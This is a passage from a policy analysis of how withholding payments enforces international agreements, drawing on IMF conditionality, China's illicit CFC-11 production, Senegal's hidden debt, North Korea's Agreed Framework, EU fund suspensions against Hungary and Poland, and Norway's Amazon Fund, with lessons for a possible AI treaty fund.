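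A country that loses investors' confidence may have to return to the IMF. Borrowers averaged six programmes between 1980 and 2015, and Kenya, Malawi, Mauritania and Senegal had 13 each. Argentina's current agreement is its 23rd. Reinsberg and colleagues call this a dependency trap, because a failed programme makes the next one more likely. Even a "permanent" interruption therefore ends only the current loan, and a government that expects the IMF to lend to it again in a few years has less to fear from losing the rest of that loan.

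The market reaction can also give the IMF's Board a reason to grant a waiver, because suspending a loan may drive investors away and deepen the crisis that the loan was meant to end. But investors will learn little from a completed review if they think the Board would have approved it anyway.

### The IMF's defence

Defenders of tough conditions argue that governments would manage their economies less carefully if rescue came easily. On this view, a high rate of interrupted loans may partly show that the IMF enforces its terms. The IMF also introduced structural conditions to address the causes of crises, so that countries would not soon need another loan. Countries' repeated borrowing makes it harder to argue that the conditions usually fix those causes.

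The IMF has admitted to some of the problems its critics describe. In its 2001 review of conditionality, it acknowledged that it may have set conditions on policies "that were unlikely to be delivered". It began trying to cut structural conditions in 2000 and tried again after 2009. Reinsberg and colleagues report that the number fell at first but was back to the level of the mid-2000s by 2014. In a later survey, two-thirds of the IMF's Executive Directors still thought conditions could be more focused.

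The IMF is reviewing the design and conditions of its programmes for the first time since 2019. The review covers 132 programmes approved between 2018 and 2024, according to the IMF's *2026 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2025), a presentation to civil society groups. It examines whether the programmes improved countries' economic prospects and whether their design took account of local circumstances. The Board was due to discuss the results in 2026, but they were still pending in July, according to Bretton Woods Project's *New Independent Evaluation Office report calls for stronger integration of climate* (2026). Without those results, the IMF's defence of its recent programmes relies mostly on individual cases such as Argentina's.

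At a meeting in April 2026, researchers and campaigners questioned whether the IMF applies its own research when it designs loans, according to Bretton Woods Project's *The IMF Review of Conditionality* (2026). They cited optimistic growth forecasts and too little attention to local politics. *Toward More Effective IMF Programs* recommends slower and more realistic budget cuts.

### What could a treaty fund copy?

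Prior actions would be the easiest type of IMF condition to transfer to an AI treaty. A fund can refuse to pay until a state has passed a law, admitted inspectors or dismantled a plant, as the donors did when they paid Russia's CFC producers to close. This works for acts that others can see, but less well for a promise not to do something in secret, because a state never finishes keeping such a promise.

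A treaty fund should probably also keep its list of conditions short. If it adds demands about procurement, reporting and domestic reform, more states will miss at least one, and the fund will have to choose between withholding money over minor failures and granting waivers so often that nobody takes the conditions seriously. Some waivers are still useful, for example when a report is late or a disaster has closed a laboratory. The fund could decide in advance which breaches it may excuse, and could rule out raising a state's limit in response to a breach of that limit.

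Giving money instead of lending it would help in two ways. A state that loses a $1 billion grant loses the whole $1 billion, while the borrower in the earlier example lost only the $50 million a year it would have saved on interest. And a fund that makes grants has no outstanding loans to protect, so it would not face the problem the IMF has with Argentina.

However, governments borrow from the IMF in a crisis, when they need money quickly and often cannot get it elsewhere, so even a short delay hurts them. A prosperous state could wait out a suspension for years. IMF programmes also end after a few years, and a government that has recovered by then may not need the IMF at all. A treaty meant to last for decades would need payments that remain valuable to states whose economies are doing well.

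The market reaction may not carry over to a treaty fund either. Investors care about an IMF suspension because it suggests that a government may have trouble repaying its debts. They would have much less reason to worry about repayment if a rich state were found to have secretly broken a technology treaty, unless they expected sanctions to follow. A treaty fund should therefore count only on the payments it controls and any other penalties that governments have firmly agreed to impose.

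The IMF's failure rates also don't predict how often states would cheat on a treaty. Many borrowers miss targets because of a drought, a fall in export prices or a parliament that votes against the required measures, and none of these would force a government to build a hidden factory. The IMF also usually learns of a missed target from the borrower's own figures, although some borrowers have supplied false ones. A state that secretly broke a treaty would try to make its reports show that it had complied.

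## What happened when funded countries hid their violations?

Funders sometimes keep paying for years while someone in the receiving country conceals a violation. Chinese firms made and used CFC-11, a banned ozone-depleting chemical, after the Multilateral Fund had paid China to phase it out. Senegal's government took on billions of dollars of debt that it did not report to the IMF. North Korea secretly bought equipment for enriching uranium while it was receiving fuel oil in return for freezing its plutonium programme.

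### CFC-11 from eastern China

In 1999 the Multilateral Fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories. Two years later it promised about $54 million more to help manufacturers of insulating foam stop using CFC-11, which forms the bubbles in the foam. China stopped making CFCs for most uses in 2007, and developing countries had to end CFC consumption by 2010. After that, only old foam and equipment should have been leaking CFC-11, so the amount in the air should have fallen steadily.

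In May 2018 a team led by the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka reported that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half since 2012. It estimated that annual global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, although governments were reporting almost no production. The measurements pointed to eastern Asia but could not identify a country.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan to narrow down the source of the CFC-11 emissions. Stations elsewhere recorded signals consistent with falling emissions in their own regions, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. But the two Asian stations recorded spikes of CFC-11 whenever polluted air passed over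 them, and these spikes grew after 2012. The researchers then used weather data to simulate how plumes of pollution travel, as they describe in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*.

They found that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. According to a summary by Nature Asia, the extra CFC-11 probably came from new, unreported production. Eastern China's increase accounted for only 40 to 60% of the global one. The rest may have come from regions too far from any station to be observed.

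The New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already reported in 2018 that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11. China inspected foam factories, shut some illegal production sites and tightened its controls on carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province convicted an insulation company and its manager. But the quantities officials reported finding were far too small to account for the emissions.

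The emissions then fell quickly. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) estimates that the region emitted about 5,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in 2019, returning to its pre-2013 level. Emissions of two related chemicals had fallen a year or two earlier, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017 and 2018, so some of the decline may have started before the scientists published anything. Eastern China may still hold up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than it did before 2013, and the foam made in the meantime will keep leaking for decades.

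#### Was it the firms or the state?

The evidence suggests that firms were responsible for the illegal production. Foam makers wanted a cheap ingredient, and the legal alternative may have become harder to get after China's limits on HCFCs took effect in 2013. The central government had little to gain, and it prosecuted offenders once the scandal broke. Some local officials may have ignored the violations, but there is no evidence that Beijing organised or approved the production.

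Whether officials knew about a violation matters less in law than in practice. The Montreal Protocol limits each country's total production and consumption, so a private firm can put its government in breach without any official knowing. The parties asked their scientific and technical panels to investigate but did not formally find China in noncompliance.

The government would have borne any loss of funding, while the firms kept the profit. As an illustration, if the firms made 20,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year and saved $1,000 on each tonne, they would have gained $20 million a year between them.

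#### What the Fund did about the money

By 2013 the Fund had no CFC payments left to withhold, but China could still lose other funding. That year the Fund agreed to pay China up to $385 million to end its production of HCFCs by 2030, according to ACHR News' *Agreement Will Eliminate China's Production of HCFCs* (2013). China was to receive $95 million over the first four years, and the Fund would verify China's performance before releasing more. But these checks covered HCFCs, so China could have passed them all while other firms made CFC-11 in unregistered workshops.

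The Fund's separate agreement on HCFC consumption, with its penalty of $160 per ODP-weighted kilogram, did not cover CFC-11 either. If it had, and if China's excess consumption had equalled the extra emissions, the penalty would have been about $1.1 billion a year, several times the whole grant. A penalty that large might have given the Chinese government a strong reason to inspect foam factories before 2018, but it might also have made the government less willing to admit what it found.

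The Fund's Executive Committee questioned China about its monitoring and asked for further reports. It apparently reclaimed none of the money it had paid for the CFC phase-out, and it kept funding China's work on HCFCs. This was defensible, since the original factories had closed as agreed and cutting off the HCFC money would have slowed another phase-out. But it meant China paid no financial penalty for the largest known violation of the Protocol's production ban.

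Better detection may be the more useful response. In July 2026 the Committee decided to pilot projects to improve atmospheric monitoring, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026). New stations in regions that existing ones don't cover would make it harder to hide production there. Monitoring works because factories that make CFC-11, or foam containing it, leak gas that the wind carries across borders.

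### Senegal's hidden debt

The IMF releases money based partly on figures that governments report themselves. Its *Misreporting and Noncomplying Purchases in the General Resources Account* sets out what happens if those figures were false and the country had not met the conditions for a payment. The managing director tells the country about the evidence, consults its government, and reports any breach to the Executive Board. The Board can then grant a waiver or demand that the country repay the money, normally within 30 days.

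The Board normally grants a waiver only if the breach was minor or temporary, or if the country has since adopted policies that serve the programme's aims. A trivial error gets a waiver automatically. If the Board asks for repayment and the country doesn't pay, the IMF stops further payments under the current loan.

These rules reach back only four years from the date on which the managing director first informed the country. Suppose a government drew $200 million in January 2020 and another $200 million in January 2023, both on false figures, and the IMF raised the matter in October 2024. The Board could use these rules to demand only the second $200 million. A government that hides a violation for long enough can therefore put the earliest payments out of reach. (Senegal also borrowed from the IMF's cheaper facility for poorer countries, which has separate rules.)

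#### How the debt came to light

Senegal's new government, not the IMF, discovered the country's hidden debt. Bassirou Diomaye Faye became president in April 2024, and in September his government announced that an audit had found much higher debts and deficits than former president Macky Sall's administration had reported. In October the IMF suspended its $1.8 billion programme, according to allAfrica's *IMF Chief Outlines Plan to Resume Grants to Senegal*. Edward Gemayel, who led the IMF's team for Senegal, said that Sall's administration had made a "very conscious decision" to understate the debt.

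Senegal's Court of Auditors published its report in February 2025. After a visit in March, the IMF (2025) reported that budget deficits for 2019–2023 had averaged 5.6 percentage points of GDP more than the official figures showed. Debt estimates kept rising as auditors checked more records. In August the IMF (2025) published a higher figure from Forvis Mazars, an accounting firm that had compared the government's records with other evidence. In November the IMF (2025) gave an estimate for the whole public sector.

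| Estimate | What it covers | Debt as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Original official figure | Central government, end of 2023 | 74.4% |
| Court of Auditors, February 2025 | Central government, end of 2023 | 99.7% |
| Forvis Mazars review, August 2025 | Central government, end of 2023 | 111.0% |
| Revised official figure, August 2025 | Central government, end of 2024 | 118.8% |
| IMF, November 2025 | Whole public sector, end of 2024 | 132% |

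The IMF put Senegal's hidden debt at $11.3 billion by the end of 2023, including some owed by state companies, according to The Financial Express' *IMF needs more data, deal on remedial measures for Senegal waiver*. That is about six times the size of the suspended programme.

People already knew about the projects behind most of Senegal's hidden debt. Finance for Development Lab's *What we learn from the new International Debt Statistics* compared the World Bank's data on Senegal's foreign debt before and after the revision, and found that, except in 2023, the government had disclosed the loans it signed but not all the money that lenders then paid out. Someone who had checked Senegal's figures against the lenders' payment records could probably have found much of the gap years earlier. In December 2025 Reuters reported that the IMF was still investigating how it had missed the debt.

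#### Two years without a payment

The Board had to either grant a waiver or demand repayment. According to The Citizen's *Senegal's billions in hidden debt, and why it is an IMF headache*, few people expected it to demand repayment, because that would have punished the government that had revealed the problem. It would also have meant trying to collect cash from a country already short of it.

The IMF instead used the threat of repayment to get reforms. Its *Frequently Asked Questions on Senegal* says the Board will decide on the waiver once the authorities have dealt with the causes of the hidden debt and agreed on policies for a new programme. The IMF wanted Senegal to put debt management under a single ministry, build a central debt database, complete an audit of unpaid bills and tighten its controls on spending commitments. By November 2025, IMF staff saw good progress, especially in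 publishing debt figures, but said the country needed to take further decisive steps.

IMF staff and Senegal's government agreed on a new three-year programme worth $2.2 billion in September 2026. *Senegal and IMF agree new $2.2 billion loan programme* (Africanews, 2026) reports that Senegal still had to take "decisive corrective measures" to support its request for a waiver. On 12 November an IMF spokesperson said that before the Board could approve the programme, Senegal needed a budget that matched its commitments, completion of the corrective measures and assurances of finance from its other partners. She would not comment on whether the president might impose the budget without parliament's consent, according to *Prêt de 2,2 milliards de dollars* (Camara, 2026).

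The Board had not approved the programme by 1 December 2026. *Traitement de la dette sénégalaise* (Sane 2026) reports that the government had expected approval in November. President Faye said that Senegal had satisfied the corrective measures and obtained the assurances it needed from other governments. But the National Assembly had rejected the revised 2026 budget, which the president then put into force by decree, and had not yet adopted the 2027 budget. Senegal was also trying to reach agreements in principle with its official creditors and bondholders by the end of December, which a financial expert quoted by Sane called somewhat optimistic.

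Senegal has therefore gone more than two years without money from an IMF programme. AB magazine's *Senegal's new president Bassirou Faye uncovered US$11bn of undisclosed debts* reports that the country's credit rating fell to B− and its foreign bonds lost 13% of their value after the government announced the audit. Investors were probably reacting more to the debt than to the suspension, since Senegal owed far more than they had thought.

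The officials who hid the debt had left office before most of these costs arrived. Their successors disclosed it and then bore those costs, which gives the next government that inherits a secret a reason to keep quiet. The waiver reduces this problem but does not remove it. A treaty fund could go further by promising in advance that a government that reports its predecessor's violation and helps end it will lose much less money than one that inspectors catch.

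#### Could the IMF have forced Senegal to repay?

The IMF's experience with overdue loans suggests that a clawback can take many years. *Payments Arrears to the Fund*, a chapter of the IMF's official history, describes how Peru limited its debt payments in 1985 even though it could afford to repay the IMF. The IMF barred Peru from borrowing in 1986, but Peru did not clear its arrears until 1993, under a new president. It used short-term loans from Japan and the United States, and the IMF then immediately lent it almost $890 million, slightly more than the roughly $840 million it had owed.

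Sudan held out longer. In 1993 the IMF's Board suspended Sudan's voting rights with 71.6% of the vote, just over the 70% it needed. Three years later it threatened to expel the country, although a senior IMF official warned that expulsion would end any chance of recovering the money. Sudan responded with modest repayments and reforms, but it still had large arrears in 1999. Neither country had necessarily given false data, but both cases show what can happen when a state ignores a fund's demand for money.

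### North Korea's frozen reactors and hidden centrifuges

Nuclear weapons need either plutonium, which forms in a reactor's fuel, or highly enriched uranium, which a state can make by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. By 1994 North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon, a plant for extracting plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel, and two much larger reactors under construction. It had also threatened to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons.

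In October 1994 North Korea signed the Agreed Framework with the United States. It would freeze its reactors and the extraction plant, and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitor them. In return, an international consortium would build two modern reactors, whose fuel is harder to use for weapons, and supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first one was ready.

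The payments were heavily back-loaded. The oil was probably worth between $50 million and $100 million a year, depending on its price, while the reactors were expected to cost about $4.6 billion. North Korea would receive the reactors' key nuclear parts only after the IAEA was satisfied that the country had declared all its nuclear material, and it would dismantle its old reactors by the time the new ones were complete. In principle, the funders could therefore still withhold most of the reward for years into the deal.

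But the payers fell far behind schedule. They had aimed to finish the first reactor by 2003 but poured its first concrete only in August 2002. Oil shipments were often late too, partly because the US Congress was reluctant to pay for them. The large reward must have looked less and less certain to North Korea.

#### The secret programme and the cut-off

In the late 1990s North Korea began acquiring centrifuge technology, including about 20 centrifuges from the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. The inspectors at Yongbyon could not detect this because they had access only to the frozen plutonium sites. American intelligence agencies, relying mainly on evidence of North Korea's purchases abroad, concluded in 2002 that it was building an enrichment plant.

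The Agreed Framework did not explicitly ban enrichment, but it committed North Korea to remain in the NPT and to carry out a 1992 declaration with South Korea in which both had renounced enrichment plants. An undeclared enrichment programme was hard to reconcile with either promise, and few people now defend it as compliant. The dispute in 2002 was over how far the programme had progressed.

American officials raised the programme with North Korean officials in Pyongyang in October 2002 and said that the North Koreans had admitted to it. North Korea later denied having admitted it. In November the consortium decided to stop the oil shipments, starting in December. North Korea then announced that it would restart its reactor, broke the IAEA's seals and expelled the inspectors at the end of December. On 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the NPT.

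The inspectors had been guarding about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs. North Korea said in 2003 that it had processed them. It tested its first nuclear device, which used plutonium, in October 2006. The consortium abandoned the new reactors that year after spending about $1.5 billion on them, and North Korea refused to let the consortium remove its vehicles and heavy machinery.

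#### Two readings of the collapse

Critics of the agreement see it as proof that payments do not deter a determined state. North Korea bought centrifuges while it was receiving oil and its relations with the United States and South Korea were improving, even though it knew it could lose both the oil and the reactors if caught. They argue that the oil subsidised a government that had only switched to another way of building a bomb, and that continuing to pay would have rewarded it for cheating. The critics gained support in 2010, when North Korea showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges.

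Defenders of the agreement reply that the cut-off ended a freeze that was holding. For eight years, inspectors confirmed that the Yongbyon reactor and extraction plant stood idle. The two larger reactors, which could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, were never finished. The uranium programme was probably years from producing a weapon. Hecker himself has argued that ending the agreement was a serious mistake, because the United States gave up control of the plutonium in response to a more distant threat.

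Both readings can be right, since they concern different decisions. The payments failed to deter the uranium programme, but this doesn't show that stopping the oil was wise. What followed suggests that it wasn't, since within two months North Korea had its plutonium back and the inspectors were gone, while the centrifuges remained hidden.

The oil decision may not have caused the collapse on its own. President George W. Bush had named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil" in January 2002, and some of his officials had wanted to end the agreement before the intelligence arrived. North Korea may also have wanted a pretext to end it. Its later investment in both plutonium and uranium suggests that the freeze might not have lasted another decade even if the oil shipments had continued.

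As a less drastic response, the payers could have stopped work on the reactors, which were the larger reward, and kept sending oil as long as the inspectors stayed at Yongbyon. That would have punished the enrichment programme while paying for the part of the agreement that North Korea was keeping. Whether North Korea would have accepted this is unknown, but it would have had more to lose by expelling the inspectors.

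### How long the violations lasted and who found them

The table compares the cases. The figure for the gain to Chinese firms uses the illustrative saving of $1,000 a tonne.

| | CFC-11 in China | Senegal's debt | North Korea's uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before discovery | About 5 years, and another year to trace the source to China | About 5 years | Roughly 4 to 6 years |
| Who discovered it | Atmospheric scientists | The next government | American intelligence |
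| Payments | About $204 million for CFCs, already promised or paid; up to $385 million for HCFC production | $1.8 billion in loans | Oil worth $50–100 million a year; two reactors worth about $4.6 billion |
| Gain from violating | Perhaps $20 million a year, to firms | $11.3 billion of unreported debt | A second route to nuclear weapons |
| What the payers did | Asked for reports; apparently reclaimed nothing | Suspended the loan and put off the decision on repayment | Stopped the oil, then abandoned the reactors |
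| Recipient's alternative to cooperating | Not tested | Expensive borrowing elsewhere | Restart the frozen reactor |

The payer's own routine checks did not find the violation in any of these cases. The Fund's verifiers examined HCFCs and registered factories, IMF staff relied on the government's accounts, and the inspectors in North Korea watched the sites it had declared. These checks could confirm that recipients were doing what they reported, but the violations were elsewhere. A fund that wants to deter secret violations probably needs to spend part of its inspection budget on evidence the recipient does not supply, such as air samples, lenders' records and foreign purchases.

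If a violation has the same chance of discovery every year, an average wait of five years implies a yearly detection probability of about 0.2. In the earlier deterrence model, with δ = 0.9, the required payment would then be about 0.56 times the yearly gain if detection ended the violation, and 1.56 times if the state continued it openly. The true probability may well be lower, because the table includes only violations that were discovered.

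### What the recipients stood to gain and lose

In all three cases, it is hard to compare the payment with what the country gained by hiding its violations. Senegal borrowed the $11.3 billion and had to repay it, so it gained much less than that sum. The government gained the ability to spend more before an election without alarming investors or the IMF. It might also have lost the IMF loan if it had reported honest figures. The loan's conditions therefore gave it a reason to lie, because a government that expects to miss a target can keep the money by falsifying the result instead of meeting the target. A larger loan would have given Senegal more reason to do either.

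North Korea's gain had no market price. If its leaders believed that nuclear weapons protected them from invasion, oil worth less than $100 million a year was unlikely to change their minds, and even two large reactors might not have been enough. But if they saw the weapons partly as something to bargain with, as some American negotiators believed, larger and more punctual payments might have worked. We can't tell from the record which was true, partly because the payers never delivered the reactors.

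The outcome depended more on what the recipient could do after losing the money. Senegal needed the IMF's approval to negotiate with its other creditors and regain investors' confidence, so it kept negotiating with the IMF for two years and accepted reforms. China could cooperate easily because closing illegal workshops required little sacrifice from the central government. North Korea could respond to the cut-off with a more dangerous violation than the one that had provoked it.

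North Korea had this option because the agreement required the spent fuel rods to leave the country only as the key parts of the first new reactor arrived, and those parts never came. For eight years, the payers bought a pause while the material for several bombs stayed in a pond at Yongbyon. By contrast, the donors who paid Russia's CFC producers withheld most of the compensation until the plants had closed for good, so Russia could not have responded to a later dispute by restarting them.

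## Has withholding money moved governments that refuse to comply?

Russia admitted that it was breaking the Montreal Protocol and cooperated with the countries funding its phase-out of ozone-depleting substances. Hungary's government under Viktor Orbán, prime minister from 2010 to 2026, disputed most of the European Union's complaints. It kept many of the contested practices for years while the EU withheld billions of euros. The EU already knew about the violations, so the dispute shows how a government responds to losing money when detection is close to certain.

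The EU turned to its budget because its main political sanction had failed. Article 7 of its founding treaty lets member states suspend a government's voting rights, but only after all the other governments agree that it is seriously breaching the EU's values. Hungary and Poland promised to protect each other from such a finding. According to Kirst, a legal scholar, the idea of making EU money conditional on the rule of law dates to 2017, when officials at the European Commission, the EU's executive, recognised how little Article 7 was achieving.

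By 2021 the EU had three tools for withholding money from member governments. They mainly apply to cohesion funds, which pay for development in poorer regions, and a recovery fund created during the pandemic.

| Tool | What the state must do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-of-law conditionality regulation | End breaches of the rule of law that put EU money at risk | The Council, where national governments vote, by qualified majority on a Commission proposal |
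| Recovery fund milestones | Carry out the reforms and investments in its national plan | The Council approves the plan by qualified majority; the Commission judges each payment request after consulting national officials |
| Conditions on cohesion money | Meet standing conditions, including respect for the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights | The Commission |

A qualified majority is at least 55% of member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. The Commission wanted its proposals under the regulation to take effect unless a qualified majority voted against them, according to the Jacques Delors Institute (2025), but the Council insisted on a qualified majority in favour. This helps a violator with allies, because four governments representing just over 35% of the population can block a suspension. Under the Commission's version, they would have needed at least 11 of the other 23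 governments to join them.

Hungary and Poland also delayed the use of the regulation. In late 2020 they blocked the EU's seven-year budget and the recovery fund, both of which needed unanimous support. They relented after the other leaders agreed that the Commission would not use the regulation until the EU's Court of Justice had ruled on its legality. The Court upheld it in February 2022, and the Commission opened a case against Hungary on 27 April, about three weeks after Orbán won re-election.

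### Seventeen promised reforms

The case was mainly about public contracts. The Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/2506* (2022) draws on a statistical study of more than 270,000 Hungarian contracts awarded between 2005 and 2021. The Commission's data showed that contracts were going to fewer firms and that firms linked to the ruling party had become more likely to win. Complying would therefore have removed a way for the government to reward its supporters.

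EU auditors had already made Hungary give up significant sums over irregular contracts in two earlier budget periods, but the problems continued. Hungary responded more quickly to the threat of a much larger loss. In August 2022, a month after the Commission set out the measures it was considering, Hungary offered 17 reforms while still contesting the findings. By December it had created an Integrity Authority to look for misuse of EU money, published a database of contracts and begun sending data to the Commission's fraud-detection system.

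The reforms that could have hurt powerful people were weaker. Hungary passed a law that let people challenge a prosecutor's decision to drop a corruption case. But the law didn't make clear what a prosecutor had to do after losing a challenge. If someone then tried to bring the case themselves, a court could reject it without hearing evidence. The Council concluded that flaws like these undermined the whole package.

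In December 2022 the Council suspended 55% of the money for three cohesion programmes in Hungary, or about €6.3 billion, according to IEU Monitoring (2022). The Commission had proposed 65%, but the Council cited the reforms Hungary had completed and suspended about €1.1 billion less.

Hungary could also bargain with its vetoes. Agence Europe's *"Megadeal" in the Council on the protection of the EU's financial interests* reports that governments linked the suspension politically to three other matters: an €18 billion loan to Ukraine and a minimum tax on large companies, both of which Hungary had been blocking, and Hungary's recovery plan. Hungary dropped both vetoes as part of a settlement in which governments also approved the plan, although the Commission could not pay out under it until Hungary had met 27 "super milestones". It is impossible to tell how much of the €1.1 billion was a reward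 for reform and how much was given in exchange for Hungary's votes.

### Losing €2.1 billion for good

If a government does not fix the problem within two years, it begins to lose suspended money permanently. Hungary lost about €1 billion at the end of 2024 and a similar amount a year later, each roughly half a percent of its annual economic output.

These losses are probably the clearest evidence against withholding money as a way to force compliance. Orbán's government knew the deadlines and conditions, and it had already lost the first billion when it let the second lapse. It did make some attempts to comply. In December 2024 it notified the Commission of a law on conflicts of interest in the "public interest trusts" that ran many of Hungary's universities. The Commission found the law insufficient and kept the measures in place, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission considers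 that Hungary has not sufficiently addressed breaches*.

There is also little sign that corruption fell. Wahl (2026) reports in *Hungary* that Transparency International ranked the country joint last in the EU in February 2026, with its lowest score so far. The campaign group ranks countries by how corrupt experts and businesspeople think they are. Three years of suspended funding had not improved these perceptions, though perceptions can lag behind events.

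### A release on the eve of a summit

Separately, the Commission had been withholding cohesion money until Hungary made its courts more independent. Hungary passed a judicial reform in 2023, and on 13 December the Commission judged it sufficient, which made about €10.2 billion available.

EU leaders met the next day to decide whether to open membership talks with Ukraine, which required unanimity. Orbán had threatened a veto, but he left the room and let the other 26 leaders agree. The European Parliament suspected that the Commission had bought his consent, according to Freund (2026), a German member of the Parliament and a prominent critic of Orbán. The Commission denied any link. If it did buy his consent to the talks, it did not buy his support for a €50 billion aid package for Ukraine, which he blocked the same night and did not accept until February 2024.

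The Parliament sued to annul the release. In February 2026 Tamara Ćapeta, an Advocate General who advises the judges, recommended annulment in the Court of Justice of the EU's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-225/24* (2026). She found that the Commission had allowed payment before the promised laws were in force or being applied, and had not explained why. But she thought the Parliament had not adequately supported its claim that the Commission had misused its powers. Her opinion does not bind the judges.

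Her reasoning suggests that requiring a fund to publish its conditions and explain every release would partly protect it against bargaining by veto. Outsiders can rarely prove why an official released money, but they could check whether the recipient had met each condition. That would make it harder to trade money for votes.

Timing alone is weak evidence that money changed a government's policy. In late May 2026 the Commission announced terms for releasing money to Hungary's next government, and on 3 June that government lifted a two-year veto on Ukraine's membership bid. Brussels Signal's *Hungary lifts veto on Ukraine’s EU accession bid* (2026) links the change to a deal between Budapest and Kyiv. The new prime minister had been asking Ukraine for guarantees on minority rights, so Hungary had a reason to change its vote that was unrelated to EU money.

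### The 2026 election

On 12 April 2026, the opposition Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats in Hungary's parliament. Its leader, Péter Magyar, had campaigned on fighting corruption and getting the frozen money released. At the end of May, the Commission offered to release €10 billion from the recovery fund and €6.4 billion in cohesion money if his government carried out the required reforms.

The government quickly joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget and which Orbán had refused to join. It also amended more than 100 pieces of legislation, according to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026). On 13 October the Council lifted the 2022 measures and restored €4.2 billion, all that remained of the original €6.3 billion. The rest of the €6.4 billion offered in May probably depends on the separate conditions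 about fundamental rights, which also cover academic freedom and asylum.

The €10 billion from the recovery fund consists of €6.5 billion in grants and €3.5 billion in loans, so Hungary will have to repay about a third of it. In November the Commission found that Hungary had met 126 of 127 milestones, according to The Brussels Times' *Hungary’s €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark* (2026). The missed milestone concerned tax rules. Euronews' *Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026) reports that its sources expected the penalty to be "minimal".

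The frozen money may have helped to defeat Orbán, since it gave Magyar a concrete promise to make and the economy had been weak for several years. But voters were also angry about corruption, prices and public services, and we cannot tell from the result alone how much each of these mattered. Hungarians had re-elected Orbán by a large margin in April 2022, when the Commission had already been holding up the country's recovery plan for months. Even if the freeze did contribute in 2026, it took more than three years and needed an election that the government could lose, and a fund could not count on such an election in an authoritarian state.

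The effect on the new government is easier to see. Magyar already wanted most of the reforms, but Hungary had to reach the recovery fund's milestones by 31 August 2026 for them to count. The deadline probably affected the speed and order of the reforms more than their direction. The government also had the two-thirds majority it needed to change the constitution.

It is too early to judge how much the reforms have changed in practice. In its July 2026 rule-of-law report, the Commission noted that Hungary still had few prosecutions and final judgments in high-level corruption cases. Freund and two other members of the European Parliament visited Budapest in the autumn. Freund reported in October that the three had found that the new laws largely met the conditions, but had said it remained to be seen how they would work.

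### Poland got its money sooner

The EU withheld far more from Poland, about €137 billion in recovery and cohesion money, mainly because the nationalist Law and Justice party had weakened the independence of the courts. It relied on the recovery fund's milestones and the conditions on cohesion money, and never used the 2020 regulation against Poland.

Law and Justice made some concessions. In 2022 it replaced a disciplinary chamber that had punished judges for their rulings, although critics said the new body kept some of the old one's faults. Besides the withheld money, Poland had faced fines from the Court of Justice of €1 million a day over the chamber since October 2021. It refused to pay them, so the Commission deducted hundreds of millions of euros from Poland's other EU funds.

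Law and Justice lost its majority in October 2023, and Donald Tusk formed a government in December. By the end of February 2024 the Commission had unblocked all the money, relying on changes the old government had made and on Tusk's plan for further ones. But many of the planned laws needed the signature of a president allied with Law and Justice, and important parts of the plan had not taken effect two years later.

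Morijn and Scheppele, legal scholars whom Wahl cites, argue that the Commission released Poland's funds too quickly and should pay only for laws that officials are applying. The opposing argument is that withholding money from a reforming government punishes it for its opponents' obstruction and may help those opponents return to power. The Commission was stricter with Hungary in 2026, when it waited for the laws to pass before releasing funds. That was easier to demand of Magyar, who had the votes to pass them.

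### Who lost out?

The regulation tries to protect people who had no part in the violation. A government that loses EU money must still pay the students, farmers and companies that the programmes support, and Hungary had to report every three months on whether it was doing so. But if a project never starts, there is no grant for the government to pay. Hungary lost €2.1 billion meant for transport, the environment and local development, and Magyar's government could not get it back.

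Students and researchers suffered more directly. The Council banned new EU contracts with the trusts that ran many universities because it doubted the trusts' independence. Students at these universities lost access to the Erasmus+ exchange programme, and researchers there could no longer get EU grants under Horizon Europe. The Hungarian government says both programmes could resume in spring 2027, more than four years after the ban began and long enough for some of those affected to have started and finished their degrees.

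Defenders of the suspension can reply that paying would have harmed citizens too. If officials steer contracts to politically connected firms, the ruling party's allies profit while the public gets worse roads for its money. The regulation's official purpose is to protect the EU budget, so a suspension can succeed by that standard even if the government never changes course. The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, concluded in 2024 that the regulation had improved this protection but risks remained.

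That defence applies less well to a treaty fund whose purpose is to stop a dangerous activity. Saving its money achieves little if the activity continues. The fund could reduce the harm to bystanders by paying universities or cities directly, but then the government would have less to lose.

### Norway and the Amazon Fund

Brazil also would not give way in a dispute with Norway. From 2008 Norway gave about $1.2 billion to the Amazon Fund, which rewarded Brazil for reducing deforestation and spent the money on conservation projects. Jair Bolsonaro, who became president in January 2019, wanted more farming and mining in the forest. His government dissolved the committees that ran the fund, and in August Norway withheld a payment of about $33 million.

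The table uses satellite measurements by Brazil's space research institute, which counts each year from August to July.

| Year ending in July | Amazon forest cleared (km²) | Status of the fund |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7,536 | Operating |
| 2019 | 10,129 | Committees dissolved |
| 2020 | 10,851 | Suspended |
| 2021 | 13,038 | Suspended |
| 2022 | 11,594 | Suspended |
| 2023 | 9,064 | Reopened in January |
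| 2024 | 6,288 | Operating |

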